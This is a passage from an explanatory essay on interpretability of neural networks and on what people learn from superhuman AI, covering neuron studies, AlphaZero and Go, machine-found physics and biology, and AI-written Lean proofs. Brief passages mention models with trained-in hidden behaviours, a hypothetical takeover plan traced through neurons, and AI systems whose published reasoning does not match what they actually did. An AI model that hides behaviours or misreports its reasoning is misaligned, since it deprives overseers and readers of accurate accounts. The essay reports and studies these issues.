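Cammarata argues that many of a neuron's seemingly unrelated responses developed from one original concept. One neuron in a language model first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Another responded to "pr", some encoded web addresses and some Bengali text. Cammarata decoded the addresses, translated the Bengali, and found "pr" words in both, according to a passage that the blogger thezvi quotes in *I Can See Everything*.

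Cammarata also retrained InceptionV1 with later improvements to its design, without changing its size or training data. He found 99–100% of the neurons in the last layer easy to interpret, whereas he had found almost none interpretable in the original. If this result holds up, it is direct evidence that making a system explainable need not reduce its capability, because engineers had made those design changes to help networks learn better. But it concerns a small image model, and Cammarata himself judged which neurons were interpretable.

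Cammarata estimates that in the language model Qwen3-32B, about 90% of neurons have one main job, another 7% have two related jobs, and researchers do not yet understand 2–4%. He counts a neuron's positive and negative responses separately. The figures depend on how weak a response can be and still count, and on what qualifies as one job, and he warns against relying on them too heavily.

News reports often compared the 90% with the 1.7% of neurons that his team at OpenAI had been able to interpret in 2023. thezvi points out that this isn't a like-for-like comparison, because the 2023 figure came from GPT-2 XL, a much older model. Hindustan Times reports that Cammarata has since re-examined a random sample of 500 of that model's neurons and thinks about 70% have one main meaning. That is still a large increase for the same model, but he had better tools and may have used a looser standard.

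#### Testing the descriptions

Goodfire followed the essay with a more technical study, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026). AI agents wrote descriptions of neurons in a related model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, and the researchers tested whether the descriptions predicted what the neurons did. Given only a neuron's description, a second model could distinguish passages that activated the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. This was a fairly easy test, because a description that mentioned the *Titanic* would rule out most random passages without showing whether the neuron also responded to other ships.

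In a harder test, the researchers switched off a neuron and replaced its strong responses with values predicted from its description. This undid 73% of the damage that such a replacement could repair. Removing the weakest 92.2% of neuron responses increased the model's prediction error by only 2.9%. The researchers acknowledge that some neurons have unrelated meanings, and the descriptions work best for a neuron's strongest responses.

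*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), a paper by two Anthropic researchers, examines both what makes a neuron respond and what it adds to a model's output. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct responds to a question about password-cracking software and to one about the Gospels. Both times it adds the name John, for the program John the Ripper and for the Gospel of John. In about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once. This supports the view that individual neurons are easier to interpret than researchers had assumed, though the John neuron plays different roles in different contexts.

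Their companion study, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), tested whether neurons are useful for safety. It reports that selected neurons generally detected harmful text better than a keyword search, but that this readable method was usually less accurate than programs trained on labelled examples. The neurons also helped an auditor find hidden behaviours that researchers had trained into models.

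#### What readable neurons leave out

IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher* reports that Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind called the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability". He thinks Cammarata is too quick to say that a neuron has a single meaning. A broad enough description can cover almost any set of responses, so the descriptions need to predict responses that their writers haven't seen. The technical study's tests were a first step toward checking whether they can.

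Some of the strongest praise came from OpenAI employees, one of whom suggested that people might remember the essay as a major moment in scientific history. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* reports that OpenAI had talked with Goodfire about an acquisition or partnership. This is a reason to give more weight to the published tests, though the praise may still be sincere. According to a comment that thezvi quotes, interpretability researchers, including Leo Gao of the sparse-transformer study, were much less excited.

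Nanda also objects that understanding some of what each neuron does would not guarantee understanding the whole network. In his example, as Hindustan Times summarises it, a neuron that detects pointed objects might contribute to a plan to take over the world when it fires together with one that represents socks. Readable neurons would make such a plan easier to trace, but someone would still have to find the right combination of neurons.

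If Cammarata is right, people can read a network's neurons without changing the network, so reading them need not make it less accurate or more expensive to train. Explaining the network still takes work. GPT-2 XL has 307,200 neurons, so a person who spent ten minutes on each and worked 2,000 hours a year would need about 26 years to describe them all. AI agents can write the descriptions much faster, but then people have to check them. The same network also contains about 47 billion pairs of neurons, not counting larger combinations.

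## Can people learn what a superhuman system knows?

Describing a network's neurons helps people only if they can understand what the neurons do together. Yampolskiy (2019) argues in *Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence* that this will sometimes be impossible with systems far more intelligent than people. He says that for some of their decisions, a completely accurate explanation would be too complex for anyone to understand, and any explanation simple enough to understand would be inaccurate.

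His example is a network that approves or rejects loans using 100 facts about each applicant. A full explanation would list every fact and every weight, but the applicant would learn nothing useful from it. A short one might include only the two most important facts, but the other 98 also contributed, and without them the decision might have been different.

A short explanation of a decision is sometimes complete and sometimes leaves out facts that mattered. Suppose a simple program adds up points for 100 facts about an applicant and approves anyone who scores above zero. One applicant's income and debts contribute −50 points, and the other 98 facts could add at most 20. Income and debts then fully explain the rejection, because nothing else in the application could have changed it. If the other facts could add 60 points, an explanation that mentioned only income and debts would leave out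 something that mattered. It is much harder to tell which case applies in a neural network, where the effect of one fact depends on others.

Yampolskiy also argues more generally, from data compression, that some decisions, like a table filled in by flipping coins, have no accurate explanation shorter than the model itself. But this doesn't establish whether the decisions people care about are among them. He also appeals to Kurt Gödel's theorem that some true statements about whole numbers have no proof in a given formal system. He matches decisions to statements and explanations to proofs, but admits that the matching need not preserve what a decision is about, so very little follows about loan decisions.

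Requiring complete accuracy also excludes most of what people call explanations. Newton's theory is slightly wrong about Mercury's orbit, yet astronomers learned from it why comets return. Yampolskiy may be right that nobody will ever have a completely accurate and understandable explanation of some decisions, but people could still learn a great deal from the systems that made them.

His second premise is that some explanations would be beyond people even if a system could state them. He expects the gap between people and a superintelligent system to be larger than the gap between a five-year-old and an adult, who has to leave out nearly everything when explaining where babies come from. He accepts that understanding an algorithm takes less intelligence than inventing it, but says both could be beyond the smartest human.

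### Recognising an answer and learning from it

Recognising a solution can be far easier than finding it. To find the two primes that multiply to 2,021,027, a person could try dividing by 2, 3, 5, 7 and so on, and would succeed on the 169th prime, 1,009. Someone given the answer, 1,009 × 2,003, can check it on paper in a minute. The difference grows with larger numbers. A computer can multiply two 300-digit primes almost instantly, but no publicly known method lets existing computers recover the primes from the product in a practical amount of time.

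Yampolskiy can't infer that people can't understand an answer merely because they could never have found it. But a person who checks a factorization by multiplying the factors hasn't learned how to factor the next number. Checking isn't always easy, either. Confirming that a quiet chess move is the best one available may take a player about as much work as finding it.

Chess is a convenient test of whether people can learn more than a system's answers, because programs have played it better than people for decades. AlphaZero, a DeepMind program, learned chess entirely by playing against itself. Even so, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022), in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, found strong similarities between human chess concepts and patterns in its network. At least some of what AlphaZero learned is therefore familiar to people.

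### Extracting new concepts from AlphaZero

In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for knowledge that AlphaZero has and people lack. They tried to teach people a few of its ideas rather than explain the whole system. One of them, Been Kim, had earlier helped to show that some popular heat maps reveal little about the network they are meant to explain.

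They treated a concept as a *vector*, a list of numbers that gives a weight to each value in one layer of the network. To find one, they compared the line of play that AlphaZero preferred in a position with lines it had considered and rated lower. As a simplified example, suppose the layer produces three numbers for each position. The numbers are (2, 5, 1) and then (3, 6, 0) along the preferred line, and (2, 1, 1) and then (3, 2, 4) along the rejected line. The second number is higher at both steps of the preferred line, so the vector (0, 1, 0), which counts only that number, separates the two lines.

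The real layers have up to 16,384 numbers. A program searched for the vector *v* with the smallest total of absolute values, which tends to leave most of its entries at zero, such that

v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ at every step t.

Here z⁺ₜ and z⁻ₜ are the layer's values at step t of the preferred and rejected lines, and the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the results. The group reversed the inequality for plans that avoid something, such as losing a piece. To focus on advanced ideas, they chose positions where two late versions of AlphaZero, one slightly stronger, ranked different moves first.

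Most of these vectors were useless or described only one position, so the group first tested whether another network could learn from them. For each vector, they collected other positions in which it separated AlphaZero's preferred line from a worse one. They took an early version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the final version in fewer than 20% of these positions, trained it on some of them and tested it on the rest. It improved more than when trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games, which suggests that the selected positions shared something learnable. This stage removed 97.6% of the vectors.

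The group then filtered for novelty. They took positions from AlphaZero's games and from grandmasters' games, and extracted the main patterns that each set produced in the network. They kept a concept only if AlphaZero's patterns reproduced its vector more closely than the grandmasters' patterns did, however many patterns they used. This removed 27.1% of the remaining concepts, so about 17 of every 1,000 original concepts survived both filters.

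A pattern that counts as novel in this sense, because it is rare in a sample of human games, could still be familiar to some grandmasters or be a new combination of familiar ideas. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that any description in words will resemble ideas people already have.

### Teaching the concepts to four grandmasters

The students were four of the world's best grandmasters, all current or former holders of world championship titles. Each first solved four puzzles for each of three or four concepts. They then studied the same puzzles with AlphaZero's moves and continuations, and solved new puzzles based on the same concepts. Nobody named or described the concepts to them. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

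| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +42 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 | +25 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +17 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 | +9 |

The changes here are calculated from the counts. The paper gives the last change as 6 points, which would be correct if the count were 7 of 16. Together, the grandmasters went from 13 correct answers out of 52 (25%) to 24 out of 51 (47%). They improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed level on three and did worse on two.

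Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12, but that standard error seems too small. If each concept counts as one observation, eight gains, three ties and two losses with a net gain of 11 puzzles imply a standard error of at least 0.3. The average gain is then less than three times its standard error, rather than seven times. The gain is still probably not due to chance, but the evidence is much less decisive than it would be with a standard error of 0.12.

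The lack of a comparison group is a bigger problem. The researchers also trained the early version of AlphaZero on random positions, so they could tell whether the concepts themselves had helped it. No grandmaster trained on random positions, so the players may simply have learned that these puzzles reward strange-looking moves. Schut and colleagues raise this possibility, though they think such experienced players already look for strange moves. They describe the study as a proof of concept and call for a larger one.

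One puzzle shows what a grandmaster could learn. The grandmaster moved a bishop straight to e3, a sensible square. AlphaZero first moved it to g5, tempting Black to chase it away by pushing a pawn to h6, and then retreated to e3. The pawn move left Black's king more exposed. A few moves later, White could give up the queen, usually worth about nine pawns, for a bishop and a knight, worth about six together, and still have the better position. The same sacrifice would have lost if the pawn had not moved.

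This explanation is short, accurate enough to use, and understandable to someone who knows how the pieces move. It explains why AlphaZero's move is good without describing the calculations behind the program's choice. The concept itself was harder to explain. The researchers could say only that it seemed to exploit an opponent's weaknesses while improving White's pieces, and they acknowledged that it wasn't clear exactly what its examples had in common. The grandmaster who studied it solved none of four puzzles beforehand and two of four afterward.

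The grandmasters therefore gained at least the beginnings of a skill, but no theory they could teach in words. Other researchers can give the published puzzles to new players, but they can't easily repeat the extraction because DeepMind has not released AlphaZero's code or games.

### How Go players changed after AlphaGo

A hundred or so answers from four people are too few to show how well a whole profession learns from a machine. Go has much better records, and its professionals have had superhuman programs to study since 2017. In *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty*, Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023) analysed more than 5.8 million moves that professionals made between 1950 and 2021. They used KataGo to estimate the player's chance of winning after each move and after the best alternative the program could find. They rated a decision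 higher when the difference was smaller.

By this measure, the quality of professional play hardly changed for 66 years, then rose sharply after AlphaGo's victory in 2016 and the arrival of other superhuman programs in 2017. Players also began to depart from known sequences earlier in their games. Before the programs appeared, the first move that departed from all recorded sequences was on average 0.61 points worse on the quality index than other moves, after allowing for the player and the stage of the game. Afterwards it was only about 0.09 points worse.

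Perhaps they had only memorised what the programs played. *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* notes that human moves have matched a program's choices far more often since 2017, which suggests some copying. But Shin and colleagues found that memorisation couldn't explain everything:

- About 60% of the human moves differed from KataGo's first choice, and these also improved.
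- By move 21, 99% of games had reached a sequence that nobody had recorded, yet moves 21 to 50 improved.
- Players responded better when an opponent left the program's preferred line, where a memorised sequence would no longer help.

These tests are better at ruling out rote copying of whole openings than copying of smaller patterns. A player who has memorised the patterns the program plays most often in one corner can use them in many games that are new as a whole, though knowing when a pattern fits would still take some judgement. The measure also depends on KataGo's evaluations, so if the program and the people who train with it overvalue the same moves, the error would look like progress.

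Evidence from players who lacked access to the programs makes it less likely that something else improved professional play in those years. *Computers and chess masters* describes a natural experiment in which Go players in the Korean army, who had no access to such a program, did not improve significantly, while their peers with access did. The same review summarises a study by Choi and colleagues, in which decision quality rose by over half a percentage point within a year of a free program's release and levelled off at about two points in less than two years. Younger players improved considerably more. The study covered nearly 750,000 moves, according to University at Albany's *AI Shapes Human Decision Making in Go*.

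This is the best-supported case of people learning from a superhuman system, with similar findings from more than one study. People again gained a skill, but they remained far weaker than the system. *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* reports that no human has had an Elo rating, the standard measure of playing strength, above 3,900, while AlphaGo Zero, a successor to AlphaGo, reached 5,185. If the usual formula held over such a large gap, the best human would win about one game in 1,600, unless the human had learned a trick like the ring attack on KataGo.

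### Recovering a law from a trained network

Chess players can use a move that they can't fully explain, but scientists usually want an explanation. Been Kim concedes that chess puzzles have no obvious counterpart in science, according to Vzglyad's *Физик описал антиутопию будущего науки из-за ИИ*, a Russian news report on an excerpt from Grace Huckins's book *The Prediction Revolution*. Kim doubts that a scientist would be satisfied with solving problems by a method they couldn't explain to colleagues.

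In the clearest example of getting a full theory out of a network, people already knew the theory. In 2022 Pablo Lemos and colleagues trained a network on 30 years of data on the motion of the Sun, the planets and large moons. For each pair of bodies, one part of the network calculated a force from their positions and from a number representing each body's mass, which the network also had to learn. The network added up the forces on each body to predict how its motion would change.

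The researchers next applied *symbolic regression* to the part that calculated forces. A symbolic regression program builds formulas from operations such as multiplication and division, keeps those that fit the data well without being too long, and changes them to make new candidates. It found a formula equivalent to Newton's law of gravitation. The method also gave accurate masses for the bodies, which the researchers had not supplied.

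The same kind of search produced nonsense when Keyon Vafa's group applied it to a transformer that had learned orbits. The results differed partly because Lemos and colleagues had built a good deal of physics into their network. They assumed that a body's acceleration equals the force on it divided by its mass, that two bodies pull on each other equally and in opposite directions, and that the force law is the same everywhere and in every direction. As a result, their network had a separate part whose output represented force, which Vafa's transformer lacked, and the program only had to find a formula for that one quantity.

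Physicists who don't know the law they are looking for may not know which parts to build in. But Miles Cranmer and colleagues had earlier found a new formula with a similar method. They trained a network on a simulation of dark matter, the unseen material that makes up most of the matter in the universe, and extracted from it a formula that estimates a clump's density from the masses around it. The formula was more accurate than the network on cases unlike the training data.

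The gravity result shows that the method can recover a correct theory, because three centuries of astronomy had independently confirmed the answer. But the researchers knew the answer when they designed the network. The dark-matter formula is new, but it is a hypothesis that they tested only in a simulation.

### A signal for Alzheimer's disease

Biologists rarely have an equation to look for. Prima Mente, a company that builds AI models of human biology, trained a model called Pleiades on DNA and methyl groups, the small chemical tags that help control which genes are active. According to GEN, a biotechnology trade magazine, Pleiades has 7 billion weights and learned from 1.9 trillion *tokens*, the small units developers divide such data into. *Human whole epigenome modelling for clinical applications with Pleiades* reports high accuracy in detecting Alzheimer's disease early.

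Pleiades uses fragments of DNA that dying cells release into the blood. Different kinds of cells carry different patterns of tags, so the model can estimate which kind of cell a fragment came from. GEN reported that fragments from brain cells and immune cells helped predict the disease. But when Goodfire examined the model's internals, it found that patterns in fragment length had the most influence on the prediction.

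Goodfire then used this finding to build a simple classifier that people can read. Goodfire reports that the classifier worked on a separate group of patients and generalised better than the types of blood signal other researchers had published. This is more useful than a heat map because a laboratory could measure fragment lengths and test the idea without Pleiades.

The signal has a plausible biological explanation. In a cell, DNA winds around protein spools, and enzymes tend to cut it between spools, so many fragments are about as long as the piece around one spool. A disease that changes which cells die, or how, could change the mix of fragment lengths. But if a blood sample stands too long before processing, white blood cells can burst and add long fragments. If a clinic processed patients' samples later than healthy people's, a classifier could appear to detect Alzheimer's when it was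 detecting the delay.

Goodfire's *Customer Story* says the project was difficult partly because data were limited, groups differed in misleading ways, and it was unclear which signals would carry over to new patients. Testing a separate group of patients helps with all of these problems, especially if another clinic collected the samples. But Goodfire was still testing its own finding, and it sells interpretability services. Goodfire's *Life Sciences* calls this the first major finding in the natural sciences to come from taking apart a large trained model. For now, people have gained a good testable hypothesis. If outside laboratories confirm it, people will have a useful sign of the disease but will still need a theory of why the lengths change.

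### Detector designs that physicists worked out later

Mario Krenn, Yehonathan Drori and Rana Adhikari studied a different kind of machine discovery in *Digital Discovery of interferometric Gravitational Wave Detectors* (2023). A gravitational wave is a tiny stretching and squeezing of space caused by events such as the collision of two black holes. Existing detectors split a laser beam, send the halves down two long arms at right angles, and compare them when they return. A passing wave slightly changes the lengths of the arms, which changes how the two halves line up.

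The group had a computer search for better arrangements of lasers, mirrors and other parts. Because there are too many combinations to try one by one, the program started from a large layout and adjusted continuous settings, such as how much light each mirror reflects. A mirror that reflects nothing has no effect, so the program could remove parts by turning a setting down to zero. After each change, a simulator based on known physics calculated how sensitive the detector would be.

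The search produced 50 designs that the researchers judged better than existing human plans. Each design lists every mirror and distance, so nobody had to extract a hidden concept from a network, but the researchers still had to work out why such strange arrangements worked. They deleted parts that made little difference, then compared what remained with effects that physicists already knew. They report that this let them explain how designs worked and find ideas that people had never explored.

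Adhikari has said that it took months to understand one early design, which sent the light around an extra ring three kilometres long. The design reduced quantum noise using a method that Russian physicists had proposed decades earlier and nobody had tried. A physicist could have understood the method already, which fits the reply to Yampolskiy that recognising a solution can be easier than finding it. But no one had thought to use it this way, and experts took a long time to recognise it even with the complete design to study.

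The physicists gained new designs and explained some of them with existing theory. Other groups can check the published designs with their own simulators, which would catch mistakes in the calculations. But only hardware can show whether engineers could build such an instrument and keep it stable. A full-size detector would be kilometres long, though a laboratory might test some of the ideas on a smaller scale.

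Krenn and colleagues expect the approach to work wherever there is a huge number of possible designs, a reliable and fairly fast simulator, and a precise goal. None of these conditions requires the design to be understandable. Krenn expects computers to produce some solutions in physics that physicists can't understand but, according to Vzglyad, he hopes tools, perhaps themselves neural networks, will break these solutions into manageable pieces. The tools would also have to show how the pieces work together, since a complete list of a detector's parts was not enough for Adhikari to understand why it worked.

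## What is still missing when a result has been checked completely?

Physicists who can't follow a computer's design for a detector have to build it to be sure it works. Mathematicians can instead have a computer check every step of a proof, which leaves almost no doubt about the result. In autumn 2026, AI systems produced proofs for two of the most famous open problems in mathematics, and computers checked both before any mathematician had mastered the arguments. When a proof's correctness is barely in doubt, we can more easily see what else people want from it.

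### How Lean checks a proof

Lean is a programming language in which people can write mathematics. In Lean, a statement is a description of the evidence that would prove it, and a proof is a program that produces this evidence. For example, the evidence that *n* is even is a whole number *k* with *n* = 2*k*. A proof that the square of an even number is even is a program that takes any such *k* and returns 2*k*², along with the calculation *n*² = 4*k*² = 2(2*k*²). Lean checks that each operation produces the kind of evidence the next one needs, so the program has to work for every even number, even though Lean never tries it on particular ones.

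Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that a small section of code, the *kernel*, does this checking. Mistakes by the person or AI model that wrote the proof don't matter, because the kernel should reject any proof that contains them.

Every proof also needs starting assumptions, called axioms. Lean can list all the axioms a theorem depends on, and ordinary mathematics needs only three standard ones, including one that lets a mathematician choose an element from any nonempty collection. If the writer had left a gap in the proof or assumed the conclusion, the list would contain an extra entry.

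The kernel itself can be wrong. In July 2026, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted Lean proof that the Collatz conjecture is false. The conjecture is that any positive whole number eventually becomes 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and triple it and add 1 when it is odd. According to IT之家's *AI 辅助“推翻”考拉兹猜想失败，Lean 4.32.2 修复内核漏洞* (2026), Kumar then discovered that the same method could make Lean accept a plain falsehood. The kernel had skipped a check on one kind of nested definition, and Lean's developers released a fix the day they received the report.

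To guard against such bugs, programmers have written other kernels in different languages. Separately written programs can share a fault, as Littlewood and Strigini warned about software in general. But according to Mint (2026), two of the newer checkers, con-leche and con-ron, come with formal proofs that they can't accept an incorrect proof.

No kernel can check whether a formal statement means what people think it means. In Lean, subtraction of natural numbers stops at zero, so 2 − 3 = 0. The statement (*a* − *b*) + *b* = *a* looks obvious, but in Lean it is false for *a* = 2 and *b* = 3, because the left side equals 3. Someone therefore has to read the final statement and the definitions behind it, which is far less work than reading the proof.

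### A certified proof of the Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859, concerns the zeta function. For a number *s* greater than 1, its value is

ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ + …

Mathematicians extend the function in a standard way to complex numbers, which have a real and an imaginary part. The extended function equals zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on. The hypothesis is that at every other zero, the real part of *s* is 1/2.

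This matters because the zeros determine how far the number of primes can differ from a smooth estimate. There are 78,498 primes up to a million, and Carl Friedrich Gauss's method estimates about 78,627, which is 129 too many (Datta, 2026, *Claude AI-led proof may have finally unlocked 167-year-old math riddle*). If the Riemann hypothesis is true, the error for primes up to *x* stays below √*x* × ln *x* / (8π) once *x* reaches 2,657. At a million, that limit is about 550.

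On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, published a four-page note saying that he and the company's AI model Claude had found a proof, and that they had also proved a generalised version for a family of related functions, the Dirichlet *L*-functions. He released the work only as Lean code, about 17 million lines in 175,187 files, with no ordinary paper. In passages that Mint quotes, he wrote that Claude "far outpaced" him near the end and that he was presenting the argument "before having mastered a massive neighbourhood around its mathematics".

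The next day, the organisations that develop Lean and its main mathematical library, Mathlib, endorsed a statement from the Lean and Mathlib communities expressing "full confidence" in the proof. The checkers had worked from an export of the proof without the original source code, in case that code contained something malicious. In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Rubinstein (2026) describes his own check at the University of Waterloo. All the files compiled, the theorems depended only on the three standard axioms, and a separately written kernel found no errors in the 1,484,729 definitions and results behind them.

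The formal statement is also unusually trustworthy. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) had described a version for Mathlib more than a year earlier, so nobody could have adjusted it to suit this proof. The statement is that if ζ(*s*) = 0, and *s* is neither a negative even integer nor 1, then the real part of *s* is 1/2. It excludes 1 because the function has a value there in Lean, although mathematicians leave it undefined. HeadTopics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* reports that Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology tested the statement further by using it to derive other statements known to be equivalent to the hypothesis.

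The theorem could be false only if a very unlikely combination of errors had occurred. Even so, Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* notes that Alpöge took his account of some parts from a machine-written summary and warned that it "might make zero sense". James Maynard, an Oxford number theorist and Fields medalist, said he was "super excited" but found it "slightly unsatisfying" that the proof had come from AI, according to International Business Times Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). He added that nobody yet fully understands the proof.

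The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers $1 million for a solution, has not decided whether to award the prize. According to Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis*, the conditions include publication in an eligible outlet, a wait of at least two years, and general acceptance by mathematicians. The institute's president, Martin Bridson, told the BBC that it had written the rules "in a pre-AI era". He also said he expected understanding the proof to take time.

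Hours after Alpöge's note, the Stanford mathematician Ravi Vakil announced a rival proof by Alessandro Masullo, a draft of more than 900 pages written without AI. Masullo released it early because of Alpöge's announcement, and Datta reports that it still has gaps in its logic. thezvi, in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, writes that Masullo himself says the draft is far from ready. The number theorist Frank Calegari, who blogs as Persiflage (2026), criticised Vakil in *Initial Thoughts on RH* for seeming to endorse the proof.

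Masullo can presumably explain the ideas in his draft, but other mathematicians can't yet rely on its conclusion. Even if the ideas turn out to be good, the draft is no use to a mathematician who only wants to know whether the hypothesis is true. Mathematicians can rely on Alpöge's conclusion, although he can't explain all of the ideas behind it.

### When the checked proof isn't the published one

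The Riemann proof came without a paper. OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, came with a paper and Lean code, but the two did not match.

The Navier–Stokes problem is whether, according to the equations, a fluid that starts out moving smoothly can reach infinite speed in a finite time. Real fluids can't do this, so it would mean that the equations had stopped describing them. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (September 2026) announced that the equations do allow it. The proof describes a whirling column of fluid that shrinks and stretches as it speeds up, while its total energy stays finite. A group of about 10,000 AI agents found the proof about 88 hours after the project began, and GPT-6 Astra spent another 17 hours translating it into Lean and checking it there.

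In OpenAI's result, the fluid starts at rest and a smooth external force sets it moving. The Clay Institute's official wording allows such a force in a proof that the equations break down, so the result settles the problem as written. But Globes' *אחרי סערת OpenAI* reports that mathematicians disputed its significance, because for them the main question was whether the breakdown can happen without a force. In November, Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University announced a proof that it can. Although Lean could certify OpenAI's answer to the official question, only mathematicians could judge whether that was the question they cared about.

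#### What Hansen's team found

When OpenAI announced the result, Scientific American reported that certification in Lean "all but guarantees its correctness". That is a fair description of the theorem, but not of the paper. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, compared the paper with the Lean code and found that the code proves different intermediate results, sometimes by different arguments.

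They first showed how this can happen with a school-level example. The expression *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1 is never negative when *x* is at least −1. They gave Astra a false proof that factorised the expression as (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)², and asked it to write that proof in Lean. Astra returned a valid proof based on the correct factorisation, (*x* − 1)²(*x* + 1). The theorem was true and Lean accepted the code, but the proof Astra had been asked to translate was still wrong.

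When an AI model's only goal is to produce code that Lean accepts, it keeps revising the code until it works. If the written argument contains a mistake, the model has to replace that part with something else. Lean can check that the code proves the theorem, but not that it uses the same reasoning as the written argument.

In OpenAI's paper, one mismatch involves a lemma, an intermediate result that the main proof uses. The lemma concerns a smooth function *F* and a second function, *N*⁻¹*F*, that solves an equation in which *F* appears. Write ‖*F*‖ᵣ for the largest size reached by *F* or any of its derivatives up to order *r*. The paper and the code make these claims:

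- paper: ‖*N*⁻¹*F*‖ₘ ≤ *C* × ‖*F*‖ₘ₊₄
- Lean code: ‖*N*⁻¹*F*‖ₘ ≤ *K* × ‖*F*‖ₘ₊₅

Here *C* and *K* are constants that depend on *m* but not on *F*. The code therefore needs control of one more derivative than the paper does, which makes its result weaker. The cause is a small difference in method. Both arguments split *F* into waves and add up a bound for each wave. The paper's bounds shrink like the inverse cube of the wave's frequency, which is just fast enough for the total to stay finite. The code's bounds shrink like the inverse fourth power, which requires the extra derivative.

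The paper and the code differ more in a second case, a bound on the effect of pressure. They split the calculation differently, use different inequalities and reach bounds that are hard to compare.

Bastounis and colleagues don't claim that the paper is wrong. In Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, Hansen says he thinks the code contains a solution, and OpenAI says that its models may have found two distinct proofs. The lost derivative may well be harmless here, since a smooth function has derivatives of every order. But a mathematician who used the paper's stronger bound on another problem would be relying on a claim that these parts of the code don't prove.

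The paper also proves that no program can guarantee a faithful translation of every mathematical text. In a precise sense, the task is harder than predicting whether an arbitrary program will ever stop running, which Alan Turing proved impossible in general. The proof rules out a method that works for every text, but it still allows a careful check of one paper, and Bastounis and colleagues carried out such a check on two of OpenAI's results. When they asked Astra to look for mismatches, it pointed out each one in a little over three minutes. They still had to confirm the mismatches by hand, which they describe as delicate and very time-consuming.

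People can therefore trust that a checked theorem is true without being able to trust the explanation published with it. Researchers have found the same problem with AI systems that give the right answer but a misleading account of how they reached it. An unreliable explanation matters more in mathematics because most readers will learn the argument from the paper.

### What mathematicians want from a proof

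Mathematicians had a similar argument half a century ago about the four-colour theorem, which states that four colours are enough to colour any map so that no two neighbouring regions share a colour. In 1879 Alfred Kempe published a short proof that other mathematicians could follow, and they accepted it for 11 years, until Percy Heawood found a mistake. Heawood still used Kempe's main idea to prove that five colours are enough, and the idea reappeared in the proof that finally succeeded.

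Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken completed that proof in 1976. They supposed that some map needs five colours and considered the smallest such map. They listed more than 1,400 arrangements of regions and showed that this map would have to contain at least one of them. For each arrangement, they used a computer to show that the whole map can be coloured with four colours if a certain smaller map can. Every smaller map can, because they had chosen the smallest map that needs five, so no map can need five colours.

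The computer calculations took over a thousand hours, and nobody could repeat them by hand. Some mathematicians doubted that this was a proof. In 2005 Georges Gonthier finished checking a version of it in Coq, a program similar to Lean. His check largely removed the doubts about errors, but the proof still gives no simple reason why four colors are enough.

William Thurston, a Fields Medal-winning geometer, argued in his 1994 essay *On Proof and Progress in Mathematics* that the controversy mainly reflected a wish to understand why the theorem is true, rather than doubts about errors. He considered human understanding the real product of mathematics, and used the derivative as an example. A mathematician can think of it as the slope of a curve, the speed of a moving object, or what a graph looks like when magnified until it appears straight. A formal definition covers all of these, but someone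 who knew only the definition would find it hard to apply the idea to a new problem.

De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, go further and argue that a proof has to be something mathematicians can share, understand and learn from. Ordinary proofs often have gaps and small mistakes, but they contain ideas that experts can discuss. They also let mathematicians check a theorem for themselves instead of taking someone's word for it. Duede's earlier defence of opaque networks relied on scientists justifying the results by other means, but with the Riemann hypothesis, nobody can read the justification itself in full.

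Anyone with a powerful enough computer can, however, download the Riemann proof and run the checkers without trusting either Alpöge or Claude. They still have to trust the checkers and their own hardware, much as an astronomer trusts a telescope. Mathematicians also accept some human proofs that no individual has read in full. The proof of the classification of finite simple groups, the building blocks of symmetry, takes up thousands of pages by about a hundred authors. But somebody understood each part of that proof when it was written.

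Whether 17 million lines of Lean should count as a "proof" is largely a question of what the word means, because the theorem is equally certain either way. De Toffoli and Duede make a stronger point about what mathematicians lose. Appel and Haken understood their whole strategy and left only the list of cases to a computer. Alpöge doesn't yet understand every part of his strategy that well. He has said he expects the method to extend to further versions of the Riemann hypothesis. Someone who understood the argument could say which of its steps would still work for those versions, whereas a checker can be used to test the steps only after someone has written the new proof.

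### Using a theorem before anyone understands it

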